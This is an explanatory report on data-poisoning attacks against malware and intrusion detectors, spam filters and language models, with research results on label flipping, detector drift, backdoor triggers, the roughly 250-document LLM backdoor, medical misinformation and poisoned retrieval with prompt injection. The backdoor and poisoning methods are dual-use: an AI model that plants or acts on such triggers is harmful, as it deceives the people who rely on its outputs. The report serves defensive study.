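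### From false antivirus labels to learned detectors

Later experiments tested whether false antivirus labels also mislead machine-learning detectors. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) introduced AndroVenom, a method of making harmless Android apps that antivirus engines consistently label malicious. Yang and colleagues explain in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that AndroVenom puts malicious files into the folder where an app keeps resources such as images. Antivirus engines scan this folder, but Drebin, MaMaDroid and other prominent Android detectors do not use features from it. A detector trained on such an app is therefore trained on the features of an ordinary harmless app labelled "malicious". The attacker can also influence which malware family the engines assign to the app.

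AndroVenom works only against detectors that ignore the folder. If a detector examined it, the added files would help distinguish the poisoned app from the harmless original. The method can also only make harmless apps look malicious, not the reverse.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove both restrictions with a method called Bi-Iocane, which they tested on Windows programs. Antivirus signatures often depend on a few specific bytes, whereas many learned detectors summarise a whole file, for instance by counting how often each byte value occurs. Small edits can therefore flip an antivirus verdict without much effect on a learned detector. Bi-Iocane disrupts those specific bytes in malware to get the label "benign", and adds short byte sequences from malware to harmless files to get the label "malicious".

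The researchers tried this on 13 antivirus engines separately. On average, they flipped the verdict on 91% of malware samples by changing about nine bytes per megabyte. They could also make harmless files look malicious to ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86% on those ten, by changing about 0.13% of a file's bytes.

They then chose 60 target files, half malware and half harmless, that clean versions of eight different detectors had classified correctly. For each target they made an altered file with a flipped label, plus slight variations of it, and added these to the training data. After retraining the detectors, they tested them on the original, unaltered targets. The table averages the results over the eight detectors, with labels that combine the verdicts of all 13 engines:

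| Poisoned files per target | Share of training data, one target | Share of training data, all 60 targets | Harmless targets flagged | Malware targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 87.5% | 96.7% |

With labels from Microsoft Defender alone, 100 poisoned files per target raised the figures to 97.5% and 98.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that defamation worked less well with 13 engines because the attack had to add more bytes to each harmless file, making it less like the original.

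The small percentages for one target come from training sets that contained the poison for all 60 targets, up to 3.7% of the data. But the researchers also attacked files one at a time, including the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. With five poisoned files and labels from the 13 engines, six of the eight detectors flagged the program. With 100 poisoned files, all eight did.

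Such a small number of poisoned files can be enough because the detector may have little other evidence about programs like the target. If the training set contains one correctly labelled copy of a program and five poisoned files that look the same to the detector, five of the six examples are labelled malicious. If it contains 200 correctly labelled versions, five poisoned files make up only about 2% of the examples, and even 100 make up only a third. An attacker should therefore find it harder to get widely used software with many versions in the training set flagged than a small firm's only product, although the experiment did not test this.

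The labelling rule also made defamation easier than usual. Yang and colleagues counted a file as benign only if all 13 engines classified it as benign, so one false detection was enough to mislabel it "malicious". Builders who use VirusTotal commonly require about ten detections. To test whether the method could reach that threshold, the researchers uploaded 30 altered harmless files to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged them rose from 0 to 25.9. For 30 altered malware samples, the average fell only from 52.4 to 29.4, so most of them would still be labelled "malicious".

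Defamation therefore appears more practical than the opposite attack, because an attacker who wants a "malicious" label needs to deceive only some of the engines, while one who wants a "benign" label has to deceive nearly all of them. Requiring many engines to flag a file reduces accidental false positives when engines make independent mistakes, but it offered little protection against files designed to trigger many engines at once.

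It remains unproven that an attacker could poison a product by uploading files publicly, because the researchers put the files into the training data themselves. A real company might never collect the uploaded files, might discard near-copies, or might scan the files again after vendors had corrected their verdicts. If an attacker uploaded 100 slight variations of a file together, a weekly near-copy check like EMBER2024's might keep only a few.

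### Why a good test score does not reveal the attack

Poisoning hardly changed the detectors' overall scores. Their average F1 was 97.43% with clean training data and between 97.28% and 97.37% in the poisoning tests. A company that compared the clean and poisoned versions before release would probably see nothing unusual.

The average false-positive rate would not be much more informative. The test set contained about 24,100 harmless files. If a detector newly flags 26 of the 30 harmless targets, its false-positive rate rises by about 0.11 percentage points. If an attack makes it flag only one harmless program, the rate rises by 0.004 points. But if that program is popular, the one error can still cause many false alarms. A vendor could find the error by scanning a collection of known harmless programs before release. Sharov said that good vendors run such tests, but no vendor can collect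 every harmless program.

The attack might succeed less often against commercial detectors than in the published tests. On a test set with nearly equal classes, an F1 of 97.4% means that a detector misclassifies about 2.6% of all files. Commercial detectors often have to keep false positives near 0.1%, which usually requires a much stricter threshold, and a defamed program would need a higher score to exceed it. The published results do not include tests at a fixed low false-positive rate.

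The six existing defences that Yang and colleagues tried did not help much. Five remove suspicious training files, and the sixth combines models trained on separate parts of the data. With labels from 13 engines and 100 poisoned files per target, the attack succeeded on 92% of all targets without a defence and on 82% to 87% with one. The five filters each removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class. Poisoned files made up only 3.7% of the training data, so a filter that ranked them as most suspicious could have removed nearly all of them, but the filters did not distinguish them well from ordinary programs. The best single result for a defence came from a detector that treats files as images, where one filter reduced the attack's success from 100% to 55%. For another detector, MalConv2, the attack's success rose from 87% to 95% with the combined models, a difference of about five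 targets.

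## Poisoning that makes a detector miss attacks

Bi-Iocane could hide malware as well as get harmless programs flagged, but the attacker had to pick each target file in advance. Other kinds of poisoning can hide a whole class of attacks, including some the attacker has not yet written. One kind gradually shifts an anomaly detector's model of normal behaviour until the attack counts as normal. Another plants a backdoor that makes the detector treat any malware containing a chosen pattern as harmless. Such poisoning may cause no false alarms at first, but the owner's response to the missed attacks can cause many.

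### Moving the boundary of normal behaviour

Many anomaly detectors keep learning from recent traffic so that they can adapt to harmless changes. Suppose a detector looks only at the size of requests to a web server. It keeps a running average, currently 500 bytes, and flags any request more than 200 bytes away from it, so anything from 300 to 700 bytes counts as normal. Each request of size $x$ that passes moves the average $c$ slightly towards itself:

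$$c' = c + \frac{x - c}{n}$$

The number $n$ sets how long the detector's memory is. Here it is 1,000.

An attacker has an exploit that takes 800 bytes. He first sends a harmless request of 700 bytes, which passes and raises the average by 0.2 bytes. The upper limit rises by the same amount, so his next request can be slightly larger. After the detector has accepted 500 such requests as normal, the average is 600 bytes, the limit is 800, and the exploit passes.

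*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can shift a detector that measures many features at once. It expresses the shift $D$ as a multiple of the detector's radius (200 bytes in the example). If the attacker supplies all the new data, $i$ requests shift a detector that forgets old data by $i/n$. A detector that never forgets shifts by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$, because each new request counts for less than the one before. A shift of half a radius takes 500 requests if the detector forgets old data and about 650 if it doesn't. A shift of three radii takes 3,000 requests if it forgets and more than 19,000 if it doesn't. Kloft and Laskov considered unlimited memory unrealistic because it also makes a detector adapt very slowly to harmless changes.

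Other people's traffic limits the attacker more effectively. Harmless requests still average 500 bytes, so they pull the running average back, and the pull grows as the average moves away. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the requests, the average stops moving when the two forces balance:

$$\nu = (1-\nu)\,D \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can shift the average by only about 22 bytes, however long he continues. He would have to send a third of all requests to shift it by the 100 bytes he needs.

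Kloft and Laskov tested this limit on real requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and on 20 exploits from Metasploit, a tool for testing computer systems by attacking them. Their detector compared the short byte sequences in each request, and they set its radius so that it flagged 0.1% of normal requests. The formula predicted that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, a simulated attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

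Those shares correspond to roughly 58,000 and 179,000 extra requests a day on a site with a million harmless requests a day, or 58 and 179 on an internal server with 1,000. The shares were this low because the exploits already resembled normal requests and lay at most 0.18 radii outside the boundary. An exploit that resembled normal requests less would require a larger share. The analysis assumes that harmless traffic keeps the same average and that the attacker knows the detector and its training data. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a Purdue University dissertation, derives similar estimates of the attacker's minimum effort for three other detection methods.

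This attack can cause false alarms directly. When the normal range moves from 300–700 bytes to 400–800 bytes, harmless requests of 350 bytes fall outside it. If 2% of harmless requests are smaller than 400 bytes, the false-positive rate rises to 2%. The attack also speeds up, because the detector doesn't learn from the requests it flags and they no longer pull the average back down.

Kloft and Laskov used this side effect as a warning sign in a longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They proposed that a detector stop updating when its false-positive rate exceeds a set limit. In their tests, 0.5% seemed a reasonable limit, five times the starting rate. With that limit in place, an attacker with 5% of the traffic could shift the average by at most 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if every harmless request still counted. However, the owner has to know which flagged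 requests are harmless, and finding out takes investigation on a live network.

### Widening what counts as normal

Poisoning can also widen the normal range instead of moving it. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes attacks on a detector that monitors traffic volume on every link of a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The detector treats traffic that those patterns explain as normal and raises an alert when too much is left unexplained. Its owner retrains it every week on the previous week's traffic.

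The attacker plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. In the week before, he adds irregular amounts of junk traffic to that route. PCA derives its normal patterns from the largest variations in traffic, so the fluctuation he created can become one of them. The flood then resembles a larger version of that pattern, and little of it remains unexplained.

The researchers tried this on traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 nodes. The clean detector missed 4% of simulated floods. When the attacker increased average traffic on the links along his route by 4%, the share of missed floods doubled, and with a 10% increase it reached 24%. He needed to know only how much traffic was entering the network at the point he controlled.

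Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% with the same 10% increase in traffic, and to more than 90% with an increase of roughly 30%. The researchers considered such knowledge unrealistic and included this attacker to find the limits of the method. They also thought that 30% extra traffic would probably attract attention.

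An attacker who spreads the poisoning over several weeks needs less traffic at any one time. In this "Boiling Frog" version, he starts with very little junk traffic and adds more each week. The owner removes flagged anomalies before retraining the detector, but each week's detector tolerates slightly more junk than the last, so it flags less of it. According to the 2008 paper, increases of 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

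Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the network traffic for their multi-week tests in 2009 because the real Abilene traffic changed so much that even the clean detector did not work consistently from one week to the next. The simulation shows that slow poisoning can succeed even in conditions where the detector should work well. It is weaker evidence about real networks, where harmless changes in traffic might disrupt the attacker's plan or make the detector unreliable even without an attack.

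*Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) classifies this as an integrity attack because it aims to cause false negatives. This classification fits both the 2006 definition and NIST's.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

A backdoor's trigger is the pattern that activates it. The attacker places the trigger in training examples labelled benign, so the detector learns to associate it with harmless files. The attacker later adds the trigger to malware.

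Suppose a company trains a malware detector on 500,000 harmless and 500,000 malicious files. Five files of each kind contain a rare combination of properties, so the combination doesn't help distinguish them. An attacker then contributes 1,000 harmless programs with that combination, about 0.1% of the new total. The combination is now about 200 times as common in harmless files as in malicious ones.

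If the detector weighs evidence the way the toy spam filter did, it divides the odds that a file is malicious by 200 whenever it finds the combination. A file that would have scored 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, now scores 33% and passes a detector with a 50% threshold. More blatant malware, with odds of 10,000 to 1, would still score 98%. To hide it, the attacker would have to contribute far more programs, choose a stronger trigger or first make the malware less conspicuous.

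As with defamation, a normal test would not reveal the attack. Only about 10 files in a million contained the combination beforehand, so a test set of 100,000 clean files would contain only about one on average.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi et al., 2020) showed that backdoor attacks can work even when the attacker doesn't control the labels. The attacker can submit a harmless program containing the trigger to a shared feed of training files, and the company training the detector will correctly label it benign. The hard part is finding a trigger that the detector will treat as important. The researchers did this with techniques for explaining a model's decisions, which show how much each feature contributes to a score.

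The researchers attacked several kinds of model trained on standard collections of Windows programs, PDF documents and Android apps. They built a tool that adds the trigger to Windows programs without breaking them, and used similar methods for the other two file types. Changing only the numbers in a dataset would not have shown that a real file can contain the trigger and still work. None of the defences they tested stopped the attacks completely, and the attacks were especially hard to stop when the poisoned files resembled ordinary ones.

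### Backdoors from ten records in a million

A more recent experiment used much less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) reported implanting backdoors by modifying as little as 0.001% of a detector's training data, or 10 records in every million. The paper does not give the size of the training set.

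The researchers used one dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and one kind of model, a neural network with five hidden layers. Each record describes a network flow through more than 80 features, such as its duration and packets per second. They trained the model on 80% of the data to recognise harmless traffic and different kinds of attack, and kept the other 20% for testing. They studied backdoors for four kinds of attack: botnet traffic, brute-force password guessing, and denial-of-service attacks from one computer or many. The trigger was a change to one or two features.

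For brute-force attacks, they reported these success rates:

| Training data modified | Records per million | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 100% |

The smallest share in the table produced a backdoor that usually failed, but other triggers worked better. When the researchers altered two packet-rate features together, the average success rate approached 100% even at the lowest poisoning levels they tried. A pair of timing features reached 80% for brute-force attacks at 0.002% poisoning, and 100% for botnet and distributed denial-of-service attacks at 0.005%. Timing features were generally the most vulnerable to single-feature triggers. Whether a backdoor is effective at 0.001% therefore depends on the trigger and the kind of attack.

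In the two-feature tests, accuracy on unmodified traffic stayed at about 97%, so an owner who looked only at the usual test scores would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. This figure doesn't give the false-positive rate, because accuracy also counts mistakes between kinds of attack, and the clean network often confused denial-of-service with brute-force traffic.

Such a small percentage of poisoned records can work because a network can learn a rule from 50 records if they share an unusual value and nothing else in the data contradicts the rule. The million other records hardly matter if few of them have that value. Training also involved up to 50 passes through the data, so it could use each poisoned record up to 50 times. For the same reason, an attacker can easily get a small firm's only product falsely flagged as malicious.

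Some of the success may not have come from poisoning. Spelter and colleagues found that clean networks can also be very sensitive to changes in particular features, so changing a timing value might sometimes make an attack look harmless without any backdoor. They did not report how often the same triggers fooled an unpoisoned network. The increase from 28% to 100% with more poison suggests that poisoning caused much of the effect, but the 28% on its own is hard to interpret.

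The attacker in this experiment could modify training records, which is more than most outsiders can do. The paper doesn't specify whether those records kept their original labels. Someone who can only send traffic would have to produce flows with the right values and get the owner to label them benign. Earlier reviewers found many faults in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and its staged attacks are probably more uniform than real ones, so one trigger could more easily work on all of them. Spelter and colleagues expect their findings to apply more widely but leave tests on other datasets and models to future work. They removed most of the backdoors by disabling parts of the network and retraining it on clean data.

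### Attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter

None of these experiments poisoned a detector that was protecting real users. The best-known attempts to do so targeted Gmail's spam filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of attacks that Google staff had observed, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". There were at least four large-scale attempts to change the filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

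Such reports can matter because few people send any. Suppose a spam campaign reaches 50,000 people and 1,000 of them report it as spam, while the spammers use 4,000 accounts of their own to report it as "not spam". A filter that trusted all reports equally would learn that only 20% of such messages are spam. The attackers would need enough accounts, but they wouldn't need to know how the filter is designed.

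Bursztein described these as attempts and did not say whether any succeeded. He said that Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so changing one classifier would not necessarily have let the spam through. He also called this kind of attack the most common form of data poisoning that Google saw. This is useful evidence about attackers' behaviour, but it comes from one company, and he did not publish the underlying counts.

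The case is still a standard example. Securelist cites it in an article on a model that Kaspersky uses against spam, to illustrate how an attacker might shift a model's decisions. The article gives the vendor's assessment of a risk rather than a report of an attack. It describes poisoning as far more dangerous to that model than specially crafted messages, because the model is only one component of a larger system and attackers cannot interact with it directly.

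Successful attacks of this kind are also harder to confirm than those that cause false positives. When Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined printer software, customers complained and the company could trace the cause within hours, but customers don't report malware they haven't noticed. Even after discovering an infection, a company would have to show that the detector missed the malware because of poisoned data and not because the malware was new. That requires the old training set, a record of who supplied each file and a clean version of the detector for comparison. Public reports don't show that this kind of poisoning often works, though they may understate how often it does.

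### How missed attacks lead to false alarms

Poisoning that widens the range of behavior a detector treats as normal can reduce false alarms at first, because the detector accepts more harmless variation along with the attack. False alarms increase later, when the owner discovers the missed attacks and makes the detector stricter.

Suppose a detector's scores for harmless events follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and its scores for attacks follow one with an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Poisoning lowers the average score for attacks to 3 and for harmless events to −0.2. The owner then lowers the threshold until the detector catches as many attacks as before. If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, the results are:

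| Stage | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarms per million harmless events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 3.09 | 82% | 1,000 | 7.6% |
| After poisoning | 3.09 | 46% | 500 | 8.5% |
| After lowering the threshold | 2.09 | 82% | 11,000 | 0.7% |

After the poisoning, analysts receive half as many false alarms, and a slightly larger share of their alerts is real. An owner who judged the detector by its alerts would think it had improved. Restoring the old detection rate would produce 11 times as many false alarms as the original detector did. The exact figures depend on the assumed curves, but false alarms would increase as long as the poisoning has made attacks harder to distinguish from harmless events.

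Lowering the threshold does little against a strong backdoor. If malware with the trigger scores lower than most harmless files, the owner would have to flag most harmless files to catch it. The owner is more likely to retrain the detector on the missed malware or add a rule that flags the trigger. Either response can cause false positives if harmless files also contain the trigger. For example, if 1% of harmless files contain it, the rule could add a percentage point to the false-positive rate. If an attacker chooses a common pattern to make the poisoned files look ordinary, this kind of repair also causes more false positives.

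No published study seems to follow an operator through this whole sequence and count the false alarms at the end. The closest measurement comes from 2009 experiments by Rubinstein and colleagues, who calculated their detector's false-positive and detection rates at every possible threshold, with and without poisoning. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the poisoned detector began to perform almost as poorly as random guessing. A detector that guesses at random can catch 80% of attacks only by flagging 80% of harmless traffic, so an operator who lowered the threshold to catch the missed floods would have faced a very large number of false alarms.

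Those experiments measured how much a lower threshold would increase false positives, but did not test whether operators would accept that increase or choose another remedy. The researchers also counted false positives only in five-minute periods when traffic on every route stayed close to its usual trend. This left out the harmless surges most likely to set off such a detector, so a lower threshold would probably cause more false positives than they measured.

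## Poisoned text in language models and the security tools built on them

Someone who wants to influence a language model may only need to publish text, whereas the attacker in Rubinstein and colleagues' experiments had to send traffic through the target network. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could check, and security teams have begun using them to sort alerts and search logs. Most of the evidence on poisoned text, however, comes from models unrelated to security.

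### How outsiders' text reaches a language model

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The first stage of training, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the public web. An outsider can add text to this data by putting up a web page, editing Wikipedia or buying an abandoned website that a dataset already lists.

In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. For a model that sorts security alerts, these could be old alerts paired with analysts' verdicts. Souly, Rando and colleagues note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less. Attackers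 also write part of every alert they cause, including their file names and the web addresses they request.

The third route, retrieval, involves no training. A program searches a store for the documents most similar to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. A security team's store might include reports from outside threat-intelligence feeds or records shared with other companies. A poisoned document takes effect as soon as the program retrieves it, and deleting it stops the effect. Unlike a prompt injection, which contains instructions, a poisoned document contains false information.

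### Poisoning datasets collected from the web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could do so.

The first method works on image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images themselves. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. At 2023 prices, $60 was enough to control at least 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M.

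To check that people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains for each one and logged the requests, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers then replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M. In one test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a chosen image as unsafe. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images that the dataset had already marked as unsafe. With 1,000 replaced images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the chosen image is harmless, the attack causes a false positive without the attacker having to write any labels.

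The second method works on text. Wikipedia doesn't allow web crawlers, so developers train models on its official snapshots, which for the English edition came out twice a month. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order, and the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An attacker could make a malicious edit shortly before that, and the snapshot would still contain it even if an editor soon undid the change.

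Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this method could poison 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% across other languages. They made no edits themselves and expected blocked accounts and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

After the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of six image datasets published a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download program to reject images whose hash doesn't match. This check stops the first attack, but it also rejects images that someone has merely resized or compressed. Of the 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. The check would discard the other 62%, although the researchers found no sign that anyone had poisoned that dataset.

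Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared lacked such hashes. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

### A backdoor from about 250 documents

Carlini and colleagues measured the share of a dataset that an attacker could control. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, questioned whether a share was the right measure. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do.

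Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents, 72 models in total.

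They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size.

Earlier work had described such attacks by percentage. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the training data. The table compares that assumption with the new result, using the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens, and the usual 20 training tokens per parameter:

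| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% of tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

Larger models may be easier to poison if an attacker needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, because developers collect that data from more places and he has more chances to get his documents in. Needing a fixed share would make larger models harder to poison, since he would have to write and place more documents. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of malicious Wikipedia edits would reach a snapshot. At that rate, an attacker could place 250 documents with about 3,800 edits to different articles. Pages of gibberish might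 get through less often, since editors could easily spot them.

A likely reason for the fixed number is that little else in the training data contains the trigger. Similarly, in the SpamBayes example, the new bidder's name scored 0.995 because 101 spam messages contained it and no legitimate ones did. With 20 times as many clean messages of both kinds, all without the name, that score would stay the same. The score for "tender", which also appears in legitimate mail, would fall from 0.83 to about 0.2, because the attacker's messages would make up a much smaller share of the spam. Souly and colleagues offer another possible reason, that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text.

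The researchers also tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. They took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model called Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many of them the model had been trained on. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same batch (a group of examples that the model processes before each adjustment). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

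Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to make the trigger work. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and did about as well on standard tests as a model fine-tuned without poison.

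### What the 250-document result leaves open

The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents would be enough for the much larger models that companies now sell. It also doesn't establish 250 as the minimum for every attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours, such as an AI agent taking a malicious action in a particular situation, need more examples.

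The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. They call earlier findings inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but they tested models of at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to survive in large models, but they did not introduce the backdoors during pretraining.

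More pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the German-language backdoor. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, even though every mixture had at first produced an almost perfect backdoor. The researchers had too few cases to explain the difference. They also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a developer's filters would have removed pages of random tokens.

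### False medical information without a trigger

An attacker can also poison a model with false claims that affect its answers to ordinary questions. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this with medical misinformation, using The Pile, a public collection of text that includes medical research papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 false medical articles with AI within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

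The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, which did not measure how harmful the answers were. The false claims were not hidden the way a backdoor is, since a question about vaccines could make the models repeat them.

Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a reposted news report, quotes the researchers' estimate for a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. Poisoning its two trillion training tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes the attacker needs a fixed share of the data.

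The results of Souly and colleagues don't show that 2,000 articles would be enough. Their trigger had little or no competition in the training data, whereas false claims about vaccines compete with true ones, which become more numerous as a dataset grows. Each of the 60 medical topics that Alber and colleagues considered came up more than 200,000 times on average. By the same reasoning, a few articles might have more influence on what a model learns about a name that hardly appears anywhere else. An obscure company's software could be such a case, although this experiment did not test it.

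Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages with a precision of 81.3%, so nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

### Poisoned records in an intrusion detector

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoned retrieval in intrusion detection. The paper's system turns each network flow into a short written description and finds the five most similar descriptions in a store of 2,000 labelled records. A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, uses those five to decide whether the flow is benign or belongs to one of nine kinds of attack.

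The attacker in this experiment adds records of real attacks with the label "benign". The descriptions remain accurate, so the system tends to retrieve these records when it examines a similar attack. The researchers ran the test three times on 499 flows, with about 50 from each of the ten classes:

| Poisoned records, relative to the size of the store | F1 | Reported "false-positive rate" | Wrong answers implied |
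|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.270 | 7.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.265 | 7.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 7.7% | 70% |
| 30% | 0.167 | 8.3% | 74% |

The researchers calculated the false positive rate in the third column by pooling errors over all ten classes, so it isn't the share of harmless flows that the system flagged. An attack that the system calls benign, for example, counts as a false positive for the class "benign". Each wrong answer puts a flow in one of the nine classes it doesn't belong to, so the pooled rate is about one ninth of the share of wrong answers. In another test, 82.6% of the answers were wrong, and one ninth of that is 9.2%, which matches the reported rate. The increase from 7.5% to 8.3% could consist entirely of missed attacks, which the poison was meant to cause.

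One or two poisoned records changed neither F1 nor the pooled rate. The researchers attribute this to the other retrieved records outweighing a single false one. If so, an attacker who wants to hide one kind of attack would need enough similar false records to make up most of the five that the system retrieves. The number needed depends more on how many genuine records resemble the attack than on the size of the store. If the store contains only two genuine records of a rare attack, three false ones could form the majority.

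However, the system was too weak to settle the matter. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines decision trees, had an F1 of 0.68 on the same flows, against 0.27 for the unpoisoned language-model system. In a separate test, only 19% of searches returned at least one record of the correct class among the five, compared with about 41% expected from picking five records at random. A system with better retrieval might do better without poison but also be easier to mislead, because it would more reliably find false records that resemble an attack.

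The researchers' defence ranked records lower if they looked out of place under their label, but it did not restore accuracy. With 30% poisoning, F1 was 0.154 with the defence and 0.167 without it. The researchers suggest that the new ranking also pushed useful records out of the top five.

They also tried prompt injection by adding instructions to one retrieved record. The instructions changed the model's answer in 0.6% to 2.4% of cases when four clean records accompanied the altered one, and in 35% to 55% when it was the only record.

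The experiment did not test the opposite kind of poisoning, in which an attacker adds descriptions of harmless traffic labeled "attack", so it gives no estimate of how many false alarms poisoned retrieval can cause. If the system usually followed its retrieved records, records that label nightly backups as attacks could make it flag the backups every night.

### Mistakes in alert triage without poisoning

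Language models also make many mistakes when nobody has poisoned them. In their test on 1,247 alerts, Tsegai and colleagues compared several ways of organising an investigation. One approach made its searches and decided in a single pass. Another, Self-Refine, reviewed its own decision afterwards. A third, Chain-of-Verification, asked itself checking questions before it settled on an answer. AIDA, the researchers' own system, had one agent propose a decision, a second challenge it and a third make the final choice. Some counts in the table follow from the scores they reported:

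| Approach | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 | False-positive rate | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 0.1% | 91 |
| Self-Refine, before review | 8 | 0.8% | 109 |
| Self-Refine, after review | 65 | 6.4% | 115 |
| Chain-of-Verification, before review | 16 | 1.6% | 104 |
| Chain-of-Verification, after review | 69 | 6.8% | 158 |
| AIDA | 12 | 1.2% | 7 |

Asking a model to check its own work increased both kinds of error. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, of which 79 had been right and 16 wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, the model changed its decision after reinterpreting the same evidence, without finding any new records.

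About 18% of the alerts came from attacks, a far higher share than most SOCs would see, and AIDA's precision was 95%. If only 1 alert in 1,000 came from an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%.

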